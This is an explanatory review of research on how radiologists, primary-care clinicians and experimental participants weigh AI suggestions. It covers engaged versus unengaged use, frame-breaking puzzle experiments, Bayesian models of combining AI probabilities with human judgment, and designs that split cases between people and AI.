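Interrogating the AI took extra time, though the researchers did not measure how much. Dr F thought it "worth the extra time". When a technical fault stopped the tool from loading, Dr V messaged a technician, phoned when nobody replied, and started another case while she waited. Eventually she went through the scan several more times and reluctantly wrote the report without the AI.

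### Breast cancer

Breast radiologists typically each evaluated more than 100 patients a day and averaged less than three minutes per case. They zoomed in on each region of the mammogram, compared the left breast with the right, and looked for changes since earlier years. Early cancers can be very faint, and one radiologist compared the search to finding a snowball in a snowstorm. Deciding whether an abnormality was malignant was even harder. The decision could depend on the abnormality's shape and edges, the patient's genes and medical history, and other kinds of scan, and these often conflicted.

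Radiologists could display the AI's marks with one click. A star meant a mass, a triangle meant a calcification (a fleck of calcium, which is occasionally an early sign of cancer), and a plus sign meant both. The tool usually marked more spots than the radiologist had. Dr C could not see why it had marked certain calcifications but not others that looked identical.

The radiologists typically glanced at the spots the tool marked and dismissed them as false alarms, which one of them called "blowing it off". They also disregarded the tool when it left a worrying spot unmarked because, as Dr I explained, nobody could cancel a biopsy on that basis. After years of checking marks that came to nothing, most of them were convinced that the tool only added a step to their work, though some thought it useful for very dense breast tissue.

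In one case, a radiologist called a patient back for more images because of a spot the AI had not marked. Dr L examined the new images and judged the spot benign. The patient might have avoided the second visit if the first radiologist had given the AI's result some weight. But nobody knew whether the benign judgment was correct, and one case can't establish how often an unmarked spot is harmless.

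### Bone age

Children whose growth or puberty is delayed may have an X-ray to show how mature their skeleton is, which helps doctors decide whether to give them growth hormone. The radiologist compares the X-ray of the child's hand with a textbook that has one standard image for each year of age, finds the closest match, and calculates whether the result is normal. The radiologists at Urbanside thought this pattern-matching task was straightforward and were enthusiastic about handing it to a computer.

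The tool automatically entered its result in the draft report. The radiologists formed their own opinion before considering the result, but the report was already on a side screen when they opened the case, so their first judgments may have been less independent than those in the other departments.

The tool's precision bothered the radiologists. It gave ages such as 11 years and 8 months, which they couldn't tell apart from 11 years and 6 months. Dr D judged one boy to be between eight and nine, then saw that the tool had put him close to ten. She went back to the X-ray and the textbook to work out why, found nothing new, and kept her answer. Another time, she and a colleague discussed whether the tool was using the wrist bones, which would have given them a reason to disagree with it, but they couldn't find out. A saliency map might have helped. Lebovitz and colleagues learned from published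 material that the algorithm could produce one, but the hospital had not installed that feature.

### Why opacity raised uncertainty, and why one group overcame it

A radiologist who is unsure about a case can ask a colleague, who can give reasons. The AI tools gave an opinion on every case, including those where the radiologist had felt sure, but gave no reasons. When the two disagreed, the radiologist knew that one of them was wrong but not which. Dr D wondered whether she knew how to read bone ages. This happened in all three departments, but the chest radiologists ended up more certain than they had been before opening the AI's results, even when they overruled the AI.

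Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that three things affect whether people interrogate an AI: how much it can reduce their uncertainty, how much time they have, and how rich their other sources of evidence are. The chest radiologists worried most about overlooking a nodule, which the tool helped them avoid, and they could examine a CT scan in many ways. The breast radiologists struggled more over whether a spot was malignant, and a triangle on a spot they had already seen helped little with that. They also had less than three minutes. The pediatric radiologists had little uncertainty to begin with and only one X-ray to re-examine. The researchers found similar attitudes to AI in every department and similar use among junior and senior staff, so attitude and seniority don't explain the pattern.

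This explanation is plausible, but three departments are too few to test it, and they differed in the disease, the images, the workload and the tool. The bone age tool dated from 2018, while the other two had been in use for several years, so the pediatric radiologists may have had less time to develop ways of checking it. The mammogram tool may also have produced so many false alarms that dismissing them quickly was sensible.

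### Engaged and unengaged augmentation

Lebovitz and colleagues call the lung cancer pattern engaged augmentation. The expert tries to understand the AI's claim, is willing to change their mind, and then agrees with the claim, overrules it or combines it with their own view. In unengaged augmentation, the expert accepts or rejects the output without relating it to what they know. A pediatric radiologist who kept or deleted "11 years 8 months" in a report without checking it would be unengaged.

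In almost all the unengaged use in the study, radiologists ignored the AI. The paper's definition of unengaged use also includes blind acceptance, but the paper describes no particular case of it. It argues that unengaged augmentation is automation. That is true of blind acceptance, because the AI then makes the decision, but a radiologist who ignores the tool is closer to working alone.

The two kinds can also be hard to tell apart. Dr F quickly dismissed two circles as bone, and in the breast department Dr Z dismissed marks because a mass had already been there a couple of years earlier. Both gave a medical reason, but the paper classes the first as interrogating the AI and the second as ignoring it. The researchers were in the room and may have seen a difference in how carefully the radiologists considered the AI's results. But they mostly describe the patterns with words such as "regularly"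 and "rarely", so readers can't check how consistent the difference was.

Engagement is also different from appropriate reliance, since a radiologist who investigates a circle carefully may still reach the wrong conclusion. The study cannot show whether the chest radiologists' changes of mind were improvements, because the researchers did not have the patients' later health records to check the diagnoses against. Other researchers have since tested radiologists on cases with reference diagnoses, using an AI that gives probabilities. The distinction between engaged and unengaged use has also been studied in the laboratory, with people solving puzzles.

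Urbanside was also a wealthy hospital with expert staff and strict oversight. Lebovitz and colleagues expect unengaged use to be more common in hospitals with fewer resources, especially if managers buy AI to save time and then press doctors to work faster.

### What clinicians do with current tools

The tools have changed since 2019, but Knowable Magazine reported in 2026 that the neural networks now used in radiology typically still don't show how they reached a decision. In *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (Imaging Technology News, 2026), Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, said that detection tools can also slow down radiologists, who have to work out which detections are real.

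Surveys and interviews suggest that radiologists still respond in both of the ways seen at Urbanside. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed radiologists who read scans remotely with a tool for detecting bleeding in the brain. A third of them (22 of 65) agreed that the time spent reviewing its false alarms outweighed the tool's benefit, and only about one in ten reported that it made them faster. They were much more willing to trust the tool when it agreed with them, so it has the least influence when it could correct a mistake. The radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* seemed to work more like Urbanside's chest department. Several described reading a chest X-ray, forming a diagnosis, consulting the AI and then rechecking the X-ray wherever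 the AI disagreed. Both papers rely on radiologists' own accounts of their work, which were not checked by observation.

Whether AI saves clinicians time may depend on their experience. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a user study with 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians, junior clinicians used the AI to structure and speed up their analysis, while senior clinicians spent extra time verifying and criticising its output.

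Direct evidence from daily practice is scarcer. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) points out that most research in radiology evaluates algorithms on their own. The most detailed recent field studies come from primary care in Kenya. Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi where patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes during a visit. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell that the clinician can choose to open, or a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge. Unlike the tools at Urbanside, it also gives a reason and suggests an action.

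AI Consult can prompt the same kind of checking as a circle on a CT scan. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a clinical officer named Njeri listened to an infant's heart and heard a whoosh, a possible sign of a congenital defect. Njeri credited AI Consult with a finding she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

At first, though, the alerts had little effect. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool, which Penda had randomly assigned. The software ran invisibly for clinicians without it, so the researchers knew which alerts they would have seen. In both groups, 35 to 40 per cent of visits initially ended with a red alert unresolved. Penda judged the alerts generally good, so it made the tool faster, had respected colleagues coach the others,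 and told clinicians how their rates compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40 per cent among the rest.

Penda's final design checked each part of the notes as soon as the clinician moved on from it. Penda had considered running the check later, when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back.

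During the period with coaching, clinicians with the tool made 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it, according to independent doctors. In the first month, the difference was only 4 per cent, which could have been due to chance. OpenAI funded the study and helped write it. The doctors judged errors from the clinicians' notes, so better notes could have looked like better care. A clinician who changed a plan just to clear an alert, without reflecting on it, would also have improved Penda's figures.

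Speaking to Knowable Magazine, Nina Kottler, a radiologist and chief medical AI officer, suggested similar monitoring. She said that if a tool is 95 per cent accurate and a radiologist accepts 99 of 100 results, someone should talk to that radiologist. This could catch a radiologist who accepts results blindly, but not one who rejects five of the 100 and picks the wrong five. Kottler also wants radiologists to learn when a tool fails, for example when the patient has moved in the scanner.

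Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a later trial of AI Consult in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomised 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged the clinicians' decision on whether to follow the advice unjustified in 716 cases.

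Blind acceptance of bad advice can account for only a few of the unjustified decisions. The panel rated only 82 alerts as neutral or worse, so at least 634 of these decisions involved advice it approved of. Most of them therefore look like under-reliance, often by clinicians who followed only part of the AI's recommendation. Some clinicians may have had good reasons that were not recorded.

Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes than those without it, and the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the other patients. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the uncertainty range ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit to patients.

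## Puzzle solvers who meet an unexpected AI suggestion

Lebovitz and colleagues saw radiologists engage with an AI or ignore it, but could not change one condition at a time to find out why. Weick's theory suggests that one cause is whether the person's frame has just failed, and the management researchers di Prisco and Dello Russo (2026) ran three experiments on this, reported in *Sensemaking and AI*. People with a working frame tend to ignore cues that conflict with it. When the frame fails unexpectedly, they look for anything that might explain the surprise, and may take seriously an AI suggestion they would otherwise have dismissed. Di Prisco and Dello Russo cite the Air France 447 crash of 2009, in which faulty cockpit indications misled the pilots even though they had been trained to disregard them in those conditions.

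### Breaking a frame with false feedback

Each participant solved four puzzles by filling in missing numbers and explaining the rule. The first two were easy, rising sequences solved both, and the software told everyone that they were right. The third puzzle also had a rising solution, but the software told half of the participants that they had got it wrong, regardless of what they had answered. The fourth puzzle was:

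4, 12, ?, 28, ?

Someone who expects the numbers in the sequence 4, 12, ?, 28, ? to rise might choose 20 and 36, adding eight each time, or 16 and 44, making each number the sum of the two before it. The AI suggested 40 and 36, which contradicts that frame because the sequence drops from 40 to 28. The suggestion was still valid, since 4 + 36 and 12 + 28 both equal the 40 in the middle, but nobody in the control group thought of it. The AI gave no reason for its answer, and participants knew only that it had scored 70 per cent in earlier tests.

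### What people did with the suggestion

The first experiment had 193 participants, all employed graduates recruited online, and 93 of them saw the suggestion. The counts below are calculated from the paper's totals and odds ratios.

| Response to the suggestion | Told they were wrong on puzzle 3 (52 people) | Told they were right (41 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected it with little or no thought | 9 | 22 |
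| Rejected it after trying to explain it | 23 | 12 |
| Accepted it without being able to explain it | 18 | 6 |
| Accepted it and explained it | 2 | 1 |

A broken frame made people more likely to accept the AI's suggestion. After negative feedback, 20 people accepted it and 32 rejected it, compared with 7 who accepted and 34 who rejected it after positive feedback. The odds of accepting were about three times as high after negative feedback, with an uncertainty range from 1.1 to 8.1. The effect on rejecting the suggestion with little thought was clearer, with odds about 5.5 times as high among people whose frame was intact (range 2.2 to 14.2).

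Di Prisco and Dello Russo describe the third row of the table as blind, or unengaged, acceptance. They sorted refusals by how much effort people reported, but acceptances by whether people could explain the answer. Someone who searched for a rule for three minutes, failed and then accepted the suggestion would therefore count as unengaged.

The suggestion and the broken frame each added about 41 seconds to the time people spent on the fourth puzzle. The researchers had predicted that the suggestion would cause a longer delay when the frame was broken, because people would then search for a rule outside their usual thinking. They did not find this interaction (p = .59). They propose that some people with a broken frame may have slowed down to explain the suggestion while others saved time by accepting it blindly. However, people who accepted the suggestion tended to take longer than those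 who rejected it (a correlation of .24), which is evidence against this explanation. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest interaction.

Participants had to click a button to see the suggestion. The analysis leaves out the 39 people who never clicked, about 30 per cent of those who had the option. They rejected the AI more completely than anyone in the table, so the study understates refusal. They resembled the other participants in personality, age and other background measures, but the feedback may have affected who clicked. People may have tended to skip the suggestion after hearing that they were right, which would fit the uneven groups of 52 and 41, although chance could easily produce the same split.

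### A broken frame or lower confidence

The results fit Weick's theory, but participants could also have produced them by comparing their own scores with the AI's. By the fourth puzzle, people with a broken frame believed they had got two out of three right, or 67 per cent, just below the AI's advertised 70 per cent. Everyone else believed they had got all three right. A participant who went with whoever had the better record would have followed the AI only after negative feedback. The feedback was also evidence about the puzzles, since someone who had just seen a rising sequence marked wrong had good reason to consider a falling one.

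People also follow AI more when they are unsure of themselves, even if nothing has disrupted their understanding of the problem. Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked 121 people to read short summaries of company earnings calls and predict whether the share price would rise. They then saw an AI's prediction with a stated accuracy of either 51 or 80 per cent. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 42 per cent of the time if their confidence had been low and 23 per cent if it had been high. They also switched more often when the stated accuracy was 80 per cent (36 per cent of the time) than when it was 51 per cent (27 per cent).

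The unconfident participants switched about as often when the AI was wrong (43 per cent) as when it was right (41 per cent), so their doubts made them more willing to follow the AI but no better at judging when it was right. But Takayanagi and colleagues measured confidence rather than changing it, so differences between the people or the questions could explain part of the pattern.

Di Prisco and Dello Russo themselves think a broken frame works partly by lowering confidence, so the two explanations overlap. An experiment could separate the two by telling people their answers were right but most others had scored higher. That would lower their confidence and leave the frame intact.

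### Problematization pivoting

In the second experiment, 50 management students solved the same puzzles while thinking aloud on a video call. This time the suggestion appeared automatically. Students with a broken frame spent an average of 106 seconds trying to explain the suggestion, compared with 41 seconds for the others. No other phase of their reasoning differed clearly between the groups. Seven of the 25 students with a broken frame accepted the suggestion, compared with four of the other 25. That difference is in the same direction as before but could easily be due to chance.

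Eleven of the twelve students who rejected the suggestion with little or no effort had intact frames. One of them said the 40 made no sense, so there was no point in working out how the machine got it.

Seven of the 11 students who accepted the suggestion stopped trying to solve the puzzle and spent all their remaining time trying to justify the AI's answer, a shift the researchers call problematization pivoting. One recalled, "I became obsessed with finding the pattern by looking at the solution". Two found a rule that worked. The other five did not but still submitted the AI's answer, even though failing to explain an answer reduced their chance of winning a prize.

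The remaining four acceptances had other causes. One student accepted the AI's answer immediately because they expected this puzzle to be harder than the one before. Three found both their own solution and a rule that explained the AI's answer, then chose the AI's answer after comparing their confidence with the AI's accuracy score.

In Klein's terms, the seven students had adopted a new frame, that the AI was right, and were searching the numbers for data to fit it. Earlier work by Maitlis and colleagues had suggested that people whose frame fails examine new cues more critically and so reach a more accurate account. These students examined the AI's suggestion at length but did not question whether it was correct. The chest radiologists at Urbanside may have avoided this mistake by checking the scan itself.

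Pivoting and acceptance are linked partly by definition, because a student who never looks for another solution has only the AI's suggestion to submit. Most students who seriously tried to explain the suggestion still rejected it (27 of 37, by the paper's counts).

*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, a 1991 review, concluded that people who explain a possibility become more confident that it is true, because they temporarily assume it and then check how well it accounts for the evidence. Tešić and Hahn also describe this rise in confidence as a consistent finding. This effect could explain the two pivoting students who found a rule, but the other five had little confidence in the answers they submitted and seem to have accepted the suggestion because they had run out of alternatives.

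### A wrong suggestion

The first two experiments used a valid suggestion, so following it did no harm. In the third, 163 people received negative feedback on puzzle 3 and then saw one of three suggestions or none. The wrong suggestion, which the researchers call absurd, replaced the 40 with 48. The acceptance counts again follow from the paper's statistics.

| Suggestion | Correct answers | Accepted it | Accepted it without an explanation | Average time |
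|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | – | – | 75 seconds |
| 16 and 44 (rising) | 90% | 19 of 40 | 5 | 88 seconds |
| 40 and 36 (valid but unexpected) | 100% | 10 of 43 | 8 | 107 seconds |
| 48 and 36 (absurd) | 65% | 12 of 40 | 12 | 118 seconds |

The absurd suggestion reduced correct answers from about 90 to 65 per cent. Fourteen of the people who saw it got the puzzle wrong, and 12 of them had copied the AI. Of the 28 who rejected the AI's answer, 26 were right, so the drop came almost entirely from the people who accepted it.

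The unexpected but valid suggestion did no such harm, though the scoring made harm unlikely. The researchers accepted any answer that fitted a possible pattern, so a person could copy 40 and 36 without understanding them and still be marked correct. The 19 acceptances of the rising suggestion are also hard to interpret, because participants gave no answer before seeing the AI's and some would probably have chosen 16 and 44 anyway.

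*Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?*, a summary by di Prisco's business school, IESEG, reports that blind reliance was even stronger when the AI's output was clearly wrong or absurd. The evidence for this is weak. Suggestion type did not significantly predict blind acceptance overall (p = .15). The difference between the absurd and rising suggestions was marginal (p = .06) and became significant only after the researchers adjusted for personality and other background measures. People also accepted the absurd suggestion less often than the rising one. All 12 acceptances of the absurd suggestion counted as blind because nobody could find a rule to explain it.

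Di Prisco and Dello Russo also warn that unprecedented events may break people's frames and may cause AI to fail too, because such events are rare in its training data. People would then rely on AI most when it was least reliable. The third experiment could not test whether a broken frame makes people more likely to accept a wrong answer, because everyone in it received negative feedback.

### Whether effort protects people

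In the third experiment, the group with the absurd suggestion took the longest and did worst. Across all groups, the time people took was almost unrelated to whether they were right (a correlation of .08). These results don't support the idea that engaging with an AI's output leads to better decisions. Much of the extra time may have gone into looking for reasons to believe the AI.

The 12 people who copied the absurd answer would have avoided that mistake if they had followed a stricter standard and refused to submit anything they could not explain. At work, the same rule could lead people to reject correct answers, because an opaque system may be right for reasons its user cannot reconstruct. The rule also fails when someone invents a convincing reason for a wrong output.

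Inventing a reason for an AI's suggestion is harder in a number puzzle than in hiring or investment, where there is some argument for almost any suggestion. The researchers therefore expect people in ordinary jobs to resist AI less than their participants did. That is plausible, but people at work can also draw on colleagues, records and years of experience, and a mistake may have much worse consequences for them than losing a small bonus.

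The effort of justifying their decisions helped people reject flawed AI suggestions in an experiment reported in *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026). Each of 129 students received eight AI suggestions for improving a research proposal they had written. Four were deliberately flawed. One, for example, cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, and another recommended irrelevant data. Half of the students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while the others also had to write a short justification for each decision. The justifications cut acceptance of flawed suggestions from 65 to 41 per cent. Acceptance of sound suggestions did not fall (81 per cent without justifications and 86 per cent with them).

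Many of the reasons students gave had little substance. When they accepted a flawed suggestion, they most often gave vague approval, such as "worth adding", and some students rejected every flawed suggestion with the same three words. Tao and colleagues therefore cannot tell whether writing reasons made students think harder or just made them slower to agree.

The puzzle solvers also had to give reasons, and a correct answer they could not explain could earn only half the bonus. Their explanation had to be for the answer they submitted, so anyone leaning towards the AI's answer had an incentive to look for a rule that supported it. Tao's students, by contrast, had to justify what they rejected as well as what they accepted, so finding a flaw was as useful to them as finding a merit.

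## Radiologists combining an AI's probability with their own reading

The puzzle solvers could only accept or reject the AI's answer, but many medical tools give a probability. A doctor can then move their own estimate part of the way towards the AI's, and researchers can measure whether the doctor moved too far or not far enough. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 227 professional radiologists. Unlike the research at Urbanside, the study had a reference diagnosis for every patient.

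### Reading X-rays with and without the AI

The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford's healthcare system. They moved a slider to show how likely they thought each problem was, and recommended treatment or follow-up where they thought it necessary. The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity (a cloudy patch where the lung should contain air) and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

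Agarwal and colleagues randomly varied what the radiologists saw besides the X-ray: nothing, the AI's probabilities, the patient's history, or both. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 algorithm that was trained on 224,316 X-rays and does not use the patient's history. Before starting, the radiologists studied 50 examples of its output and had to correctly answer questions about the instructions.

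Most of the participants (159) saw each patient only once, with 15 patients in each condition. To learn how one person's opinion of the same X-ray changed, the researchers also had 33 radiologists in Vietnam read the same 60 patients' X-rays in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings to let them forget the cases. Another 35 read 50 patients' X-rays without the AI and then again with it.

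Most of these conditions have no definitive test, and doctors usually order further tests only when they already suspect a problem. Agarwal and colleagues therefore asked five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai to judge every case from the X-ray and the patient's history. A finding counted as present if the average of the probabilities they gave was above 50 per cent.

The AI scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which was better than 78 per cent of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined the AI's probability with a radiologist's own scored 0.88, so using both could improve the score, but the radiologists did not achieve this gain. In the table, "error" is the distance between a radiologist's probability and the reference answer, which is 0 or 1.

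| | With neither | Effect of seeing the AI | Effect of seeing the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the AI's probability | 0.212 | 0.040 smaller | No clear change |
| Error | 0.226 | No clear change | 0.009 smaller |
| Time per patient | 154 seconds | 6 seconds longer | 8 seconds longer |

In the average, gains and losses offset each other. Seeing the AI's probability helped radiologists when it was very low, but hurt them when it was in the middle of the range. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but hurt those who had been confident that there was no finding.

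These results depend partly on whose opinion defines the right answer. When Agarwal and colleagues used the other participants' readings as the standard instead, the AI outperformed only 43 to 48 per cent of the radiologists, and error rose by 0.008 to 0.019 when radiologists saw the AI's probability. In another check, which kept the experts' average as a probability, error fell by 0.006. The finding that AI assistance had no large average benefit is therefore more robust than the finding that the AI outperformed most radiologists.

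The benefit of the history is less certain too, because the five experts who set the standard had also read it. The benefit disappeared when the standard came from participants who had seen only the X-ray. But under that standard, a radiologist gets no credit for noticing something that only the history reveals.

### How a perfect reasoner would use the AI

Bayes' rule describes how far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. It works with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not:

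posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are what the radiologist believed before seeing the AI's output, and the posterior odds are what they should believe afterwards. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. A ratio of 6 means the AI is six times as likely to produce this output for a patient who has the disease as for one who doesn't.

Suppose a radiologist reads an X-ray and puts the chance of pneumonia at 20 per cent. The odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. The AI's output has a likelihood ratio of 6, so the new odds are 1.5, which is a probability of 60 per cent. (These numbers are invented.)

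That answer is right only if all of the AI's evidence is new to the radiologist. The radiologist and the AI looked at the same image, and both readings may rest on the same cloudy patch. If the patch accounts for a factor of 2 in the 6, the radiologist has already counted it, and only a factor of 3 is new. The right answer is then about 43 per cent.

| What the radiologist does with the AI's evidence | New odds | Probability |
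|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.25 | 20% |
| Gives it full weight and ignores the overlap | 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 | 60% |
| Gives it half weight and ignores the overlap | 0.25 × √6 ≈ 0.61 | 38% |
| Gives full weight to the new part only | 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 | 43% |
| Gives half weight to the new part only | 0.25 × √3 ≈ 0.43 | 30% |

Giving evidence half weight means taking the square root of its likelihood ratio, because two pieces of evidence that each have a ratio of √6 combine to give a ratio of 6.

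### Two errors that pull in different directions

Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists made both of the errors in the table. They gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, which the paper calls automation neglect. They also treated the AI's evidence as if it were independent of what they had seen themselves, which it calls signal dependence neglect. The model that best fitted their behaviour was roughly:

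new odds = (own odds)^0.88 × (AI's likelihood ratio)^0.26

An exponent of 1 would give the AI's evidence full weight, which would be correct if all of it were new to the radiologists. They gave it about a quarter of that weight. In the invented example, this formula raises the radiologist's probability from 20 to about 32 per cent.

Underweighting makes people move too little, while ignoring the overlap usually makes them move too far because they count the shared evidence twice. In the table, a radiologist who makes both errors ends up at 38 per cent, only five points from the right answer. Correcting only one error would leave the radiologist's estimate further off, at 60 per cent if the weight is corrected or 30 per cent if the overlap is.

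The errors also differ in the harm they can do. A radiologist who only underweights the AI adjusts their estimate in the right direction, but not far enough. If that adjustment changes the diagnosis, the new diagnosis is the one a perfect reasoner would have chosen, so seeing the AI's probability can't make this radiologist's decisions worse on average. Ignoring the overlap can make decisions worse, because it may move the estimate in the wrong direction.

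For example, a radiologist sees a striking white patch and puts the chance of an opacity at 60 per cent, while the AI gives 30 per cent. The AI would normally give a much higher number for a patch like that, so its 30 per cent is a reason for doubt. But the radiologist considers the number on its own and becomes more confident, because only about 15 per cent of the reference answers in the experiment were positive. The radiologists' behaviour fits this account. When the AI's probability was between 20 and 60 per cent, they raised their own on average, whereas a perfect reasoner would have lowered it.

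The researchers then sorted readings by comparing how useful the AI's output seemed on its own with how useful it was to someone who had already read the X-ray.

| The AI's evidence, taken on its own | Share of readings | Effect of seeing the AI on error |
|---|---|---|
| Points the right way and is not overstated | 25% | 0.095 smaller |
| Points the right way but is overstated | 52% | 0.032 larger |
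| Points the wrong way | 23% | 0.042 larger |

Weighted by their shares, these three effects add up to almost exactly zero, which is why the average showed nothing.

Fear of being sued can't be the whole explanation, though it might seem a simpler one. It could make radiologists willing to raise a probability but not to lower it, and they did lower their probabilities when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. A bigger reservation is that Agarwal and colleagues registered the experiment in advance but not the model. The model also relies on inferring what each radiologist noticed in an X-ray from the probabilities they reported.

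### Sending each case to a person or to the AI

Radiologists don't reason perfectly, so they shouldn't necessarily see the AI's output for every case. A perfect reasoner should, because they could ignore it if it added nothing. Agarwal and colleagues calculated whether each case should go to the AI, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's probability. They priced a radiologist's time at $10 a patient and the AI's at nothing. They weighted a false alarm half as heavily as a missed finding, a ratio they inferred from the radiologists' own recommendations.

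For airspace opacity, the AI should take almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should read 51 per cent of cases, most of them without the AI. Showing a radiologist the AI's probability helps when the AI is confident that there is no opacity, but the AI does even better alone. When the AI is unsure, the radiologist does better without it. Compared with radiologists reading every case unaided, the most accurate division of cases reduced costly errors and saved $4.90 of the $10.

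Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a different task. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, they asked people online to judge whether statements were true, with or without a probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The best policy let the AI decide when it was confident and sent the other statements to people along with its probability. Leaving out the probability made almost no difference. They worked out these policies from one round of data and tested them in another, and every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result.

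*Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-authored the radiology experiment, has proposed that hospitals have the AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest. The clinicians would see the AI's output only when they were unsure.

The savings may be smaller in practice, because the calculation treats each finding separately. If the AI is confident about a patient's lungs but not about the heart, a radiologist still has to read the X-ray. Radiologists might also read differently if they knew they were getting only the hard cases. And when the AI was confident but wrong, no radiologist would be reviewing the case to catch the error.

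### The case for keeping both

A person may have information the AI lacks, which is one reason to keep a person involved. An opacity in a patient with a persistent cough is probably pneumonia, but without a cough, cancer becomes more likely. CheXpert had no information about which patients were coughing. This advantage may not last, since newer systems, such as AI Consult in Kenya, can read the notes too. The advantage is also a reason to give a person the case, but not necessarily to show that person the AI's probability.

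Responsibility is a stronger reason for using both a radiologist and an AI. The law often holds the individual clinician liable for a mistake, and most of the AI tools American regulators have approved support a doctor's decision without replacing it. The best design is different when a person has to make every decision. In the fact-checking experiment, people who had to judge every statement did clearly better when they saw the AI's probability, and a simple three-level signal worked about as well. Hospitals can't assume the same benefit, because the radiologists showed none on average.

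The remaining argument is that people could learn to combine the evidence better. Radiologists who reasoned perfectly would use the AI in many more cases. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) mathematically models people who never learn this and completely ignore the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. When the overlap is small, even a weak AI helps them. When it is moderate, a weak AI does harm and only a strong one helps. When it is large, people are always better off without the AI's advice. In all three situations, a sufficiently good AI does better alone than with a person.

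The fact-checking data support the same conclusion. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol in their calculations, the best division of work was negligibly better than leaving everything to the AI. This is an estimate based on how people responded to GPT-4o, since nobody repeated the experiment with the newer model.

Training also has to address the right mistake. According to the radiology experiment, underweighting came from people discounting the AI. In the fact-checking experiment, people gave the AI about the right weight but were overconfident in their own judgment. Telling people how accurate the AI is might help with discounting but would do little about overconfidence.

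Some evidence suggests that knowing one's own limits helps radiologists as well. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the same 227 radiologists on 15 findings, using a yes or no for each. They agreed with the experts 90.1 per cent of the time without the AI and 90.6 per cent with it. Among equally accurate radiologists, those who were better calibrated, meaning that their confidence more closely matched their accuracy, gained more. A difference of one standard deviation in calibration was associated with about half a percentage point of extra gain, as much as the average gain. The link was weaker in several of Martin's checks, and nobody has shown that improving a radiologist's calibration would produce the gain.

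Practice alone changes how people use a tool, though not necessarily for the better. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists in an American health system who used an AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30 per cent of the clots it flagged in the first year, and 12 per cent by the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or stopped checking.

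Radiologists who moved the cursor over about a quarter of the AI's alerts agreed with 91 per cent of the clots it flagged. Agreement was 81 per cent both among those who rarely did so and among those who did so most often. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the radiologists who rarely looked at the alerts bypassed the AI, while those who looked most often vetted it. This resembles the difference between unengaged and engaged use at Urbanside.

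Developers could also reduce the overlap by training AI to concentrate on information people are not already using, as Alex Moehring, a co-author of both experiments, suggested to MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy. The resulting AI might be less accurate but more useful to a doctor.

### Doctors working with language models

CheXpert outputs only numbers, whereas a language model can suggest diagnoses and give reasons for them. Early results with language models were still similar. In a 2024 trial of 50 physicians, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median diagnostic reasoning score was 76 per cent with a language model and 74 per cent without. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

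A more structured way of working has produced better results. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) built a system in which the clinician and the AI each assess a case, and the AI then summarises and comments on where they agree and disagree. In a trial of 70 clinicians, accuracy was 85 per cent when the AI gave its opinion first, 82 per cent when the clinician did, and 75 per cent when clinicians used conventional resources. The summary may help with the overlap problem because it makes the clinician compare the two opinions instead of just adding them together, but the trial did not test the summary separately.

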